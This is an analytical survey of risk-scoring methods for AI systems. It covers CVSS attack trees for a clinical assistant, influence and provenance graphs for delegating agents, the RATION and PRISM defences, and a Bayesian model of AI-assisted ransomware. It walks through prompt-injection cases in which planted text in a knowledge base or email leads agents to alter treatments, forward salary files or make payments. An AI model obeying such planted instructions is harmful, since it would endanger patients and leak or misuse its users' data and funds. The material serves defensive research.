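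Their argument works if anyone skilled enough to take over a device can also deceive a clinician, but not if the two steps are independent. Suppose an attacker gains control of the prompt with probability 0.2 and then succeeds in changing the treatment with probability 0.5. A reviewer who catches half of the harmful changes lowers the second probability to 0.25, and the whole attack's chance of success falls from 0.10 to 0.05. The minimum rule would show no benefit, because the lowest probability on the path is still 0.2. A clinician's ability to recognise a dangerous dose probably doesn't depend much on how the attacker got in, which suggests the benefit would be real.

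Approval does affect the score when the preconditions are still weak. With both text guardrails and approval, the execution step and the path each score 1.62, the same as with all six measures for the preconditions.

Human approval alone scores worse than the guardrails. The execution step would have low complexity but require user interaction, so it would score 2.84. Normalising the text, a level 2 measure, gives a better (lower) score of 2.22. Under this method, a filter for unusual wording ranks above a person who checks the treatment.

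This ranking depends on how Nagaraja and Bahsi classify the filter, because they don't measure how well it works. Attack complexity can only be low or high, so any guardrail that raises it multiplies the score by 0.57, whether it stops 20% of injections or 99%. Adding two more guardrails makes no difference. A team choosing between a filter and a reviewer would need to test how often each one stops an attack.

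### Planted text can avoid the preconditions

The branch assumes that every prompt injection begins with one of the five preconditions. This makes sense for direct injection, since an attacker can't type a prompt without access to the assistant. But indirect injection may need none of them. If the assistant looks up drug interactions in an outside knowledge base, an attacker can plant an instruction in a drug's entry and wait for a clinician to ask about that drug. This can work even if the clinician's account, device and connection are all secure.

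The tree includes hiding an instruction in outside material only as part of the execution, after the attacker has gained control of the prompt. The companion paper, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), describes a more suitable precondition for indirect injection: the assistant uses outside resources without sanitising what they return.

We can see how much this matters by giving planted text its own path. Assume that anyone can write to the outside source, so that its precondition scores 3.89. The attacker will use whichever path is easier:

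| Mitigations | Direct injection | Planted text | Higher of the two | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Harden the five preconditions | 1.62 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Harden the five preconditions and add human approval | 1.62 | 2.84 | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| Add text guardrails only | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Add text guardrails and human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 |

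The package with the best score now achieves nothing, because planted text bypasses all six of its measures. Guardrails become the better investment. Human approval also regains its value, because it comes after both kinds of injection and can stop either.

If only registered contributors could write to the knowledge base, the precondition would score 2.84. Hardening the other five would then reduce the base score to 6.5, which is still worse than the score with guardrails added. The hospital could also sanitise outside content or stop using sources that strangers can edit, but the published packages don't include a measure aimed at the source.

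ATAG's rules for the trip planner have the same flaw, which makes sanitising the traveller's request look much more effective than it would be.

### Why most paths score 7.5

Nagaraja and Bahsi score 15 branches across the three goals and give 13 of them 7.5. The exceptions are intercepting web traffic, at 5.9, and flooding the assistant with prompts, at 6.5.

They give two reasons. They chose realistic attacks that work over a network against a system with no mitigations, so the steps tend to get the highest value on every metric. They also rate each goal as causing high damage of only one kind, such as damage to integrity. This makes the impact always 3.60, and because exploitability can't exceed 3.89, no path can have a base score above 7.5, so the scores are bunched at the top of the possible range.

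Nagaraja and Bahsi reply that the absolute score matters less than how far it falls when a hospital adds mitigations. They also point out that the tree shows differences that the score doesn't. For example, prompt injection and orchestrator errors both score 7.5, but they need different fixes because the first depends on users' devices and weak guardrails, while the second depends on whether the orchestrator checks the tasks and data it receives.

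This helps a team that has already decided which branch to work on, but it doesn't help a hospital choose between branches, which is often what a risk score is for. Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge Bahar and Wazan's earlier finding that CVSS scores vary too little when analysts score individual attacks on language models, but they argue that scoring whole paths should produce more variation. Here, 13 of the 15 untreated branches are still tied.

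Their companion paper separates the branches better. It rates likelihood from 1 to 5, according to how much technical skill and knowledge of clinical work an attacker needs:

| Branch | Likelihood (1–5) | CVSS exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 4 | 3.89 |
| Poor separation of sessions | 3–4 | 3.89 |
| Orchestrator errors | 2–3 | 3.89 |
| Tampering with the model | 2–3 | 3.89 |
| Intercepting web traffic | 3 | 2.22 |

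According to Nagaraja and Bahsi's companion paper, tampering with the model requires access to its weights or training process, while prompt injection requires only ordinary access to the assistant. The CVSS method gives both attacks the same score. It also ranks intercepting web traffic as the hardest of the five attacks, but in the companion paper Nagaraja and Bahsi consider it at least as likely as two of the others.

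The companion paper also distinguishes between kinds of medical harm. It multiplies likelihood by an impact from 1 to 5, giving scores of 20 for a missed critical illness, 16 for a corrupted medication recommendation, 12 for an unauthorised procedure and 9 for mixing up two patients' information. In the CVSS version, all four would have an impact of 3.60, as would leaking records or blocking access to them. Wunder and colleagues mention earlier criticism that CVSS doesn't reflect consequences for human life, for example when analysts score flaws in medical devices.

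However, the two researchers based these ratings on their judgement and left validation by clinicians and security practitioners to future work. The companion paper shows that CVSS loses some plausible distinctions, but it can't establish that its own ranking is correct.

### What the score can't represent

*Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) argues that a calculation on such a tree has a clear answer only if the analyst specifies the question properly. The path score here answers a question like "How difficult is the hardest step on the easiest route?", but a hospital would probably rather know how likely a patient is to come to harm.

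CVSS scores aren't probabilities, so a fall in exploitability from 3.89 to 1.62 doesn't mean that attacks will succeed 58% less often. Wunder and colleagues report that FIRST says CVSS measures severity and shouldn't be used to measure risk. *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, also warns against using CVSS as the only tool for assessing risk. Because critics had questioned the design of the base-score equation, NIST (2022) examined whether it matches its maintainers' expert opinion.

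Nagaraja and Bahsi reply that vulnerability databases are among the most comprehensive data sources in the field, and that estimates made without them would be inherently vague. The databases make the reasoning easier to check, because another analyst can look up the flaw behind each step. But the flaw may have little in common with the step. A malicious user, for example, is a person who decides to misuse legitimate access, and an analyst can't infer from a software flaw how often clinicians or patients do that.

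Nagaraja and Bahsi also accept that CVSS version 3.1 has no direct way to describe some problems with language models, such as agents that call each other in endless loops. For prompt flooding, they had to derive the values themselves because the flaw they chose had no official version 3.1 score. They propose moving the trees to version 4.0, which has more detailed metrics.

The rule for the execution step's complexity can lower the base score when an analyst finds more ways to attack. Initially, four of the five preconditions have low complexity and one has high complexity. Suppose an analyst finds three more ways to control the prompt, all with high complexity. The four–four tie gives the execution step high complexity, and its score falls to 2.22. The base score drops from 7.5 to 5.9, even though the attacker still has all the original options. Nagaraja and Bahsi call this treatment of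 ties conservative, but it is optimistic for a defender because it makes the attack look harder.

Nagaraja and Bahsi leave alerts, logging and audits out of the exploitability score because these don't usually make a single attack harder. They treat such detection measures as useful additions that limit the damage, and say that including them would make the score harder to interpret.

Attackers can try more than once. As in the payment example, an injection that works in 30% of independent attempts is almost certain to succeed within ten. If monitoring leads the hospital to block the attacker after two attempts, the chance falls to 51%. Blocking the attacker doesn't make a single attempt harder, so a hospital that scored only the difficulty of one attempt would see no reason to pay for monitoring.

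The line between prevention and detection is also hard to draw consistently. Nagaraja and Bahsi give credit for short-lived session tokens because they shorten the time a stolen token is useful, but not for frequently replacing access keys, which limits the useful life of a stolen key in much the same way.

### How consistently people assign CVSS scores

The method relies on CVSS values that other people chose and on the researchers' own choices about how each mitigation changes those values. Two studies suggest that such choices often differ.

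Wunder and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to score common types of flaw. One was stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code on a web page and it runs when somebody visits. In FIRST's examples, this requires user interaction because the victim has to open the page. Only 58% of participants gave that answer.

Planted prompts raise almost the same question, because the hidden instruction takes effect only when a clinician asks something that makes the assistant read it. If an analyst followed FIRST's example, planted text would score 2.84 instead of 3.89 before any mitigation. Adding human approval would then not change its score, because the metric would already be set to "required". The value of a level 4 measure could therefore depend on a judgement that experienced scorers disagree about.

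The participants also disagreed about an attack that intercepts network traffic. About 60% said an attacker could carry it out from anywhere on the network, while nearly 30% said the attacker had to be on an adjacent network. In the healthcare model, choosing "adjacent" would lower the score of the branch for intercepting web traffic from 5.9 to 5.3.

Nine months later, 59 participants rescored two of the same flaws, and 68% of them changed the severity of at least one. More years of experience with CVSS didn't improve accuracy, but consulting the official documentation did. Most participants still considered CVSS useful.

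*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) instead compares published scores from the US National Vulnerability Database with those from 266 other organisations, such as software companies. For 194 of these organisations (73%), the median flaw differed from the database's version on at least one of the eight metrics that make up a base score. This covers only flaws that both sides scored. The share falls to 48% if we assume that the database agrees whenever it adds no score of its own.

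The disagreements mostly concerned attack complexity, user interaction and impact. In the healthcare model, text guardrails work by changing attack complexity, and human approval works by changing user interaction. If two organisations disagreed about the attack complexity of the flaw behind a step, one could score the step 3.89 and the other 2.22, a difference as large as the full effect of the guardrails.

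The majority rule replaces the borrowed complexity value for the execution step, so this disagreement would affect that step through the preconditions. Two of the four low-complexity preconditions would have to change to "high" before the majority changed. An analyst could recalculate the tree with each disputed value set both ways and check whether the preferred package of mitigations stays the same. Nagaraja and Bahsi document their choice of flaws, which makes such a test possible, but they don't report one.

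Zhang and colleagues found that agreement has improved since 2025. They also found a risk in automating the scoring, because a model trained on one organisation's scores can lose up to 40% of its accuracy when it predicts another's.

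## Permission graphs for agents that delegate

The healthcare model scores routes into a single assistant. A company that runs several agents also needs to know what they can do together, because one agent may be able to use another's rights by asking.

Suppose a payroll agent may read salary files but can't contact anyone outside the company. A mail agent may write to outside addresses but can't open salary files. The two exchange messages because the payroll agent sometimes asks the mail agent to send a payslip to a former employee.

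An outsider could email the mail agent a hidden instruction to request the salary file from the payroll agent and forward the reply, and neither agent would exceed its own permissions. An auditor who reviews each agent's permissions separately would miss this risk, because the payroll agent has no way to send the data out and the mail agent has no salary data of its own.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem on Android phones, where one app reads a user's Gmail credentials and passes them to another app that has internet access. Those apps collude on purpose, but the payroll and mail agents can cause the same problem just by trying to be helpful.

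### Drawing an edge between two agents

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that a security review should count what an agent can do through other agents as well as what it can do itself. He represents this with an influence graph. Each node is an agent, and an edge from one agent to another means that the former may be able to influence the latter. Two kinds of permission can create an edge:

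- **A shared resource.** If one agent can write to a file or queue that another can read, the edge runs from the writer to the reader.
- **A message channel.** If two agents can communicate directly, edges run in both directions.

The message rule applies even when one agent only gives orders and the other only carries them out. When the payroll agent delegates sending a payslip to the mail agent, the mail agent still returns something, such as a notice that delivery failed. That notice may quote text from an outsider, which the payroll agent will then read. Parisel mentions returned content, tool outputs and injected prompts as ways influence can flow back up a delegation.

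This rule is cautious because the model records only whether a channel exists. Even a filter that reduced every reply to "sent" or "failed" would not remove either edge.

### Scoring the edge

An edge stays in the graph only if its score reaches a threshold that the company chooses. The score comes from a number that Parisel calls the blast radius, which measures how far apart two resources are in the company's structure:

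d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole company as 0, a division as 1 and a department as 2. F ranges from 1 to 2 and depends on the more sensitive of the two resources.

For a message channel, the edge's score is the largest blast radius between any action one agent can take and any action the other can take. For a shared resource, it is the largest blast radius between anything the writer can write and anything the reader can read. The resources that determine the score can be different from the ones through which the agents interact.

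Suppose the salary files belong to the finance division and the outside mail gateway to the communications division. Only the whole company contains both, so D is 0. With Parisel's value of 1.75 for a resource that gives access to confidential data, the score is 1.75 × 0.5 = 0.875. In his worked example, he sets the threshold at 0.21875, so the two agents would be connected.

He also limits how widely one agent's rights may spread, counting the rights of every agent it can influence. His example sets this limit at 0.5. In the payroll case, each agent has one permission, so its spread is zero when measured alone. Once the graph connects the agents, each has a spread of 0.875, which exceeds the limit.

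The score depends heavily on where the resources sit in the company's structure:

| Smallest unit containing both resources | Score | Edge at a threshold of 0.21875? |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 0.875 | Yes |
| Division | 0.21875 | Yes |
| Department | 0.055 | No |
| Team | 0.014 | No |

If the human resources department kept the salary files and had its own outside mail gateway, the edge would disappear, even though the outsider could steal the same data in the same way. Raising the sensitivity can't correct this, because each step down the hierarchy divides the score by four, while F can at most double it. Parisel designed the formula this way so that sensitivity never changes the order of the levels.

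### What the influence graph can find and miss

Parisel's condition for least autonomy has three parts. No agent's rights may spread beyond the limit, the company must have approved every edge, and no pair of agents may meet his test for collusion. "Collusion" here doesn't imply intent. The test looks for three patterns:

- An agent that can approve access can also influence the agent that would use it.
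- An agent that wants access can influence the agent that approves it.
- A path connects rights in two areas that the company has decided to keep apart.

The payroll case fits the last pattern, but only if somebody has declared that salary records and outside mail must stay separate.

The pattern in which one agent influences an approver is especially useful because a list of permissions wouldn't reveal it. In Parisel's example, one agent writes evidence into a review queue, and a second agent reads the queue and decides whether to release what the first wants. Both agents' rights stay within the limit, but the first can mislead the second.

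However, the threshold can hide this danger. The edge between these agents scores 0.21875 only because the approver may also read an engineering policy, which is far from the requester's finance documents. If an administrator withdrew that right, the score would fall to 0.055 and the test would no longer report a problem, even though the requester could still write misleading evidence. A company looking for manipulated approvals would do better to set the threshold to zero for that check and accept more false alarms.

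Parisel's procedure also allows a company that fails the test to revise its thresholds instead of its permissions. Changing the thresholds may be reasonable after a review, but it can let the company pass without making anything safer.

Parisel contrasts his edges with those of ordinary attack graphs, which have explicit preconditions. His graph combines permissions, so an edge is an abstraction unless the analyst can link it to a realistic workflow, and even then it isn't a demonstrated attack. A path of several edges is even weaker evidence, since one agent might influence the next through a queue, and that agent might influence a third through an unrelated file. To find out whether the payroll path works, testers would have to plant an instruction in an email and see whether salary data comes out.

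The graph also doesn't represent time. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) addresses this by distinguishing the rights an agent has received from those it may use now. If a monitor reports that the mail agent has read a hostile message, the system can restrict the payroll agent's part of that task, even though the payroll agent's credentials are still valid. An alert about an agent that delegated work can also restrict the agents below it in the chain of delegation, while unrelated tasks continue. The paper illustrates these rules with worked examples but doesn't test them. The restrictions also can't begin until something detects the attack.

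### Whose authority and whose words

An influence graph doesn't show who gave an agent its task or which text led it to act. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking these in two separate graphs. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. The provenance graph records where content came from and where it can go. An inbox appears in both, because an agent needs permission to read it and strangers can write to it.

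In the main example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in her inbox. One message contains a payment request. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading, and the payment service accepts the finance agent's valid credential. The delegation graph could have stopped this payment if the read-only limit had been passed on with the task.

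Now suppose that a manager also asks the agent to pay any invoices that are due. Three requests for a payment show why the agent's software needs both graphs:

| Source of the request | Does the delegation graph allow it? | Does the provenance graph allow it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager | Yes | Yes | Pay |
| Hidden text in a supplier's email | Yes, she delegated payments | No, a stranger wrote it | Refuse |
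| A trainee with no right to pay | No | Yes, the trainee wrote it | Refuse |

Checking only authority would let the hidden text through. Checking only provenance would let the trainee use the agent as a confused deputy.

The provenance check is harder than it looks in the table. Even a legitimate payment takes its amount and account number from a supplier's email, so a rule against any outside influence would block every invoice payment. The software has to distinguish text that supplied the details from text that caused the action, but a language model mixes both in one context. Checking the account number against a list of approved suppliers' accounts would avoid part of this problem.

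In the payroll case, the delegation graph allows every step, but the provenance graph shows that the request came from an outsider and that salary data is about to leave the organization. A program that checked only the final email might miss this, so Surapani and colleagues argue that it must also consider earlier steps. After reviewing 89 sources, they conclude that one of the main unsolved problems is how to limit what an agent can do by combining permitted actions.

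### RATION: limiting risk during a task

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) limits what an agent can accumulate during one task. For example, a hidden instruction might make an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent may have permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline.

RATION sets limits for each task instead of drawing a graph. Before a task starts, a language model reads the user's request, extracts explicit limits, such as a permitted recipient or a maximum of three emails, and assigns the task to a category. RATION uses earlier runs in that category to get a list of permitted tools and normal ranges for three quantities: tool calls, calls that change something or contact a third party, and tokens (the units of text a model processes). By default, the threshold for each quantity is the 95th percentile of those runs.

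An ordinary program then checks each tool call. It blocks calls that break an explicit limit or use a tool outside the list. If a call would exceed the threshold for normal use, the program prompts the agent to reconsider and raises the threshold by half, so a threshold of 10 calls becomes 15, then 22.5. Raising the threshold avoids constant interruptions, but the attacker may have deceived the agent that is prompted to reconsider.

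Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks in which hostile text reaches the agent through its tools. They built the normal ranges from an undefended agent's runs on each benchmark's requests, leaving out whichever group of requests they were about to test.

| Benchmark | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
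| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

The agent often completed more tasks under attack with RATION, presumably because the attacker distracted it less. Without an attack, the largest drop in task completion was five percentage points on AgentDyn, where the margin of error is about 12 points. A stricter defence, which gives the agent only a few preselected tools, lowered attack success on DTap to 11.2% but cut task completion under attack to 27.3%.

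Most of RATION's benefit came from rules about individual calls. On AgentDyn, these rules alone reduced attack success from 53.7% to 22.4%. Adding explicit limits on totals reduced it to 9.1%, adding the list of tools reduced it to 5.9%, and adding the normal ranges reduced it to 1.4%. The normal ranges also reduced task completion under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%, and in DTap's telecom tests they didn't lower attack success. The results therefore support RATION as a whole more strongly than they support the idea of tracking accumulated risk.

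Attacks adapted to RATION succeeded more often. In the telecom tests, an automated search for effective wording raised the attack success rate from 6.4% to 15.7%. The successful attacks mainly changed the tool descriptions, which RATION treats as trustworthy. Restoring the original descriptions before each run reduced the success rate to 1.2%. RATION used about a third more tokens in these tests than an undefended agent.

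The payroll theft might need only one file and one email, so it would probably stay within any normal range. RATION could still stop it if the user had named a permitted recipient. But if the user had asked the mail agent to "answer today's messages", there might be no rule limiting recipients.

### PRISM: removing tools before a task

Another approach is to decide which tools an agent receives. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker will sometimes take control of an agent's goal, and aims to limit the damage. Its graph has a node for each tool. An edge runs from one tool to another if the first tool's output has the right format for an input of the second, or if text from that output often reappears in that input during test runs.

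They also use the term blast radius, but for a different quantity:

blast radius = high-risk tools reachable from the entry tool / all high-risk tools

High-risk tools are those that cause irreversible effects or can send data out. As in the directory game, the defender moves first and the attacker then chooses the best entry point. PRISM looks for the set of tools that minimises this worst case while keeping the predicted task completion rate above a chosen level.

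To learn which tools a task needs, PRISM removes some of them in an isolated test environment and checks whether the agent can still finish. This can give a different answer from counting how often the agent uses a tool. In one example, an operations assistant had to find a failed software release in the logs and report it. It used a command terminal in 31% of runs, but read copies of the logs in cloud storage when PRISM removed the terminal. The final set of tools left an attacker only one of the original 21 high-risk tools, the one that files bug reports.

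PRISM groups similar tasks into roles, and a separate model assigns each new task to a role based on the task's description. Luo and colleagues tested the system on 325 tasks with 160 tools from three public benchmarks, using four language models and repeating each experiment five times. The last row below comes from 486 prompt-injection cases in AgentDojo, one of those benchmarks. Progent checks each tool call against policies, which the researchers wrote for this comparison.

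| Measure | All tools | Progent | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tools available | 45.7 | 14.0 | 9.9 |
| Blast radius | 100% | 33.8% | 15.9% |
| Tasks completed | 79.4% | 76.3% | 78.2% |
| Injection cases with a high-risk action | 58.2% | 20.5% | 6.1% |

PRISM therefore lowered task completion by 1.2 percentage points but made the blast radius much smaller. It also asked a user to confirm extra rights in 6.8% of sessions, which the completion rate doesn't reflect. Without the search for the attacker's best entry point, the blast radius rose to 27.3% while task completion stayed almost the same, so counting tools is a poor substitute for checking what an attacker can reach through them.

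The injection result is better evidence of security than the blast radius. An attacker who controls the agent's goal may not need one tool's output to feed another, because the attacker can use the hidden text to direct the agent to any tool it still has and to supply the inputs. Luo and colleagues did check the graph against 200 combinations of tools and entry points, and it included 93.8% of the tools actually reached. All seven missed cases involved credentials the agent had passed on in ordinary language.

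The benchmarks are simulations, and Luo and colleagues warn that real tools return more varied results. They also tested only single agents. In the payroll case, PRISM would probably keep the tool that reads salaries and the tool that sends mail, because each agent needs one of them. The dangerous connection is between the agents, so pruning each agent separately wouldn't remove it.

### When least privilege has no unique answer

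PRISM searches for a small set of tools that is still sufficient, in line with the principle of least privilege, which says that a principal should have only the rights its task requires. But a task can have more than one minimal set of sufficient rights, with neither containing the other. If a task needs operations a and b, one permission might allow a, b and c, while another allows a, b and d. The vendor would have to offer a narrower permission to remove either extra right.

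*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) used the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish to measure how often a task has more than one minimal grant. A grant is a set of permissions, and it is minimal if it allows the task and no other sufficient grant allows only some of the same operations. In Microsoft Graph, whose permissions Entra agent identities can hold, 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks had more than one minimal grant. The range covers three ways of granting access, and the highest figure is based on only 24 tasks. For Google, the share was 3.2% of 2,822 tasks. Xu attributes the lower share to narrower permissions for each service.

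Reading the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, is one of these tasks:

| Permission | Operations allowed | Operations that change something | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| bigquery | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| cloud-platform.read-only | 565 | 61 | 27 |

Under least privilege, a company can reasonably choose the read-only permission if it fears altered data, or the permission that reaches fewer services if it fears leaks.

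A single risk level can hide the difference between permissions that an application could choose from. Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4. To list and create certain access grants, an application can use a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses through which software requests an operation) or one that reaches 11. Microsoft rates both at level 4, although each allows something the other doesn't.

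Xu also asked six language models to choose from lists that mixed minimal grants with larger ones. They chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good as the chosen one on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one. A test that only checked whether the grant was minimal would pass nearly all of these choices.

The percentages describe tasks that Xu generated from the vendors' tables, so agents in real use may run into the problem more or less often. Vendors could remove many cases by adding intermediate permissions. Until they do, Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. PRISM already offers administrators several sets of tools for each role. One alternative for the operations assistant let the assistant comment on existing bug reports instead of creating new ones.

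Administrators can also use the influence graph to compare these grants. The bigquery permission lets an agent write data that other agents read, which could add edges from that agent to the others. The read-only permission could add edges in the opposite direction, because it lets the agent read from many more places where other agents write. Which permission is safer may therefore depend on what the company's other agents are allowed to do.

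## A Bayesian network of AI-assisted ransomware

AI can also add to a company's risk from outside, when criminals use it to plan and carry out a break-in. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate how much more damage criminals would do with AI than without it. They express the damage as an expected annual loss, the average dollars lost per year to all attacks of one kind. According to GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, few published threat models show how much harm AI's cyber capabilities might cause.

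The researchers built nine models, ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage. Their worked example is ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. The attacker is a group of about ten people with roughly $1 million in resources. Its victims are companies with 75 to 250 employees and revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The group breaks in through a flaw in an internet-facing system, copies confidential files and then encrypts the originals. It can then demand payment for the key and for not publishing the data.

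### Nine steps that can fail

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of how attackers behave. It lists 14 tactics, which are aims such as getting into a network or spreading to other machines, and gives techniques for achieving each one. Murray and colleagues decided against drawing an attack tree for a typical company network because one network couldn't represent the variety of victims, there is little data on particular set-ups, and experts would have had to estimate too many probabilities.

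They include a tactic only if failing at it would defeat the attack. This rules out persistence (keeping access after a restart, for example), because a fast group can manage without it. They also leave out evading defences and stealing credentials, since other steps already account for these. Of the 11 tactics that remain, scouting for victims and preparing tools always succeed in the model, because otherwise the attempt would never begin. The other nine can fail:

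| Tactic | What the group must do | Most likely chance of success | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Exploit the flaw | 60% | 25–90% |
| Execution | Run its own programs | 50% | 20–90% |
| Privilege escalation | Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Discovery | Find the important servers and data | 85% | 70–95% |
| Lateral movement | Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
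| Collection | Gather sensitive files | 90% | 75–95% |
| Command and control | Stay in contact with its programs | 90% | 80–100% |
| Exfiltration | Send the files out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Impact | Encrypt files and disable backups | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the most likely values for attacks without useful AI help gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. These values come mainly from industry reports and the researchers' own judgement, because attackers seldom publish their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks.

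### From one attempt to a year's losses

The model combines four factors:

expected annual loss = groups × attempts per group per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

With the researchers' values, this is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million

To estimate the number of groups, they assume that about 700 affiliates (criminals who rent ransomware from its developers) are active and that 200 of these are ten-person groups. They then assume that 40% of those groups attack companies of the right size, 40% of these both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those break in through software flaws, which leaves about ten groups. Plausible changes to the percentages give anything from 1 to 40 groups, and that range alone would put the loss anywhere from about $10 million to $410 million.

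The number of attempts is also uncertain. The researchers calculate that a group could manage at most about 150 a year, but they estimate 350 from records of successful attacks and 400 from the income needed to keep a group motivated. They settle on 200, which is above the maximum they calculated. The estimates of 350 and 400 assume a 10% chance of success. At the model's 6.4%, they would be about 550 and 625.

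The damage consists of ransom payments and recovery costs. About 30% of victims pay a ransom, at an average of $550,000, which comes to an average of $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery costs another $650,000, including lost business. That is about four fifths of the damage, so a company that refuses to pay the ransom still bears most of the cost.

### Turning test scores into estimates of AI help

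Murray and colleagues add AI to the model using two tests of hacking ability. Cybench consists of 40 competition puzzles in areas such as cryptography and web security. In BountyBench, an AI system has to detect, exploit or repair real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

In the Bayesian network, the two test scores are the starting nodes, and arrows run from each to the factors it is supposed to inform:

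| Test | Factors |
|---|---|
| BountyBench | Number of groups, attempts per group, initial access, execution, privilege escalation |
| Cybench | Lateral movement, impact, chance that the victim pays, size of the ransom, recovery cost |

The researchers didn't ask for new estimates of the four steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success, so AI doesn't change their chances in the model.

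Some of these links are weak. Cybench doesn't test negotiation, for example, but the researchers use it for the victim's decision to pay because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well an AI system could encrypt files. They acknowledge that neither test is ideal for this.

The network represents a score as the hardest task that the AI system can complete, but the conversion from a real score is rough. On BountyBench, the best agent known to the modelers in October 2025 had found five flaws, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the model treats the agent as able to find the 14 easiest flaws. The agent therefore gets credit for 12 flaws that it missed and none for the three hardest that it found.

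The difficulty ranking is itself an estimate. The researchers merged four rankings that a language model produced using a method from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). For Cybench, they used the fastest human team's time on each puzzle.

### Nine experts and five simulated ones

No data links these scores to the success of real attacks, so the researchers asked cybersecurity experts to estimate the connection. They approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and revised their answers.

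In the discussion, some experts pointed out limits that better hacking wouldn't remove. Criminals need a reputation, or even a deposit, before a ransomware operator will accept them as affiliates, and whether a victim pays often depends on company policy. Other experts replied that AI could help weaker groups most, or find more damaging data to threaten victims with.

Because this process is slow and expensive, the human experts worked only on the example described here. For all nine models, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, play five experts with different backgrounds. Its probability estimates for the ransomware model were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts predicted a much larger increase in total losses than Claude did, in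 some cases more than ten times as large.

This disagreement doesn't show which side is right. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this may only be because one language model gives similar answers when simulating different experts. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less help from an AI system that could solve harder tasks, which makes little sense because the stronger system could also solve all the easier ones. The human estimates had flaws too. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer at every level of ability.

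The human estimates for current AI may also assume a system that is too strong. The experts had considered only five BountyBench tasks, so the researchers chose the hardest one whose difficulty rank didn't exceed 14th. They describe their choice as 13th, but their table lists it as 16th. By their own rule, they should apparently have used a task ranked 3rd.

### How small gains multiply

The table below combines the baseline with the most likely values from the simulated experts. "Current" means AI in October 2025. "Saturated" means AI that can reliably complete every task in both tests. The damage row weights the ransom by the chance that the victim pays.

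| Factor | Without AI | Current AI | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Impact | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| The other four steps together | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Whole attack | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
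| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Product of all factors | $104 million | $246 million | $555 million |

(The first product is $104 million instead of $102 million because the researchers rounded the damage down to $0.8 million.)

Current AI improves execution more than any other step, by 22%. The gains at five steps multiply, making the whole attack 63% more likely to succeed. Combined with slightly more groups, more attempts and greater damage, this more than doubles the loss.

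Murray and colleagues divide such an increase among its causes with Shapley values, a method for dividing a joint result fairly. If the model only multiplies its factors and every factor increases, each factor's share is the logarithm of its own increase divided by the sum of all the logarithms. For the current-AI column, the higher chance of success accounts for 57% of the increase, the extra groups for 21%, the greater damage for 13% and the extra attempts for 8%. A defender could use this breakdown to decide where AI help most needs countering, although it doesn't show what a countermeasure would cost.

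### Ranges from millions to billions

The products in the table are only illustrations, because they ignore the uncertainty in each factor. The researchers' full method instead turns every estimate into a range of possible values. The program picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the results. After 100,000 draws from the simulated experts, the results are:

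| Result | AI level | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
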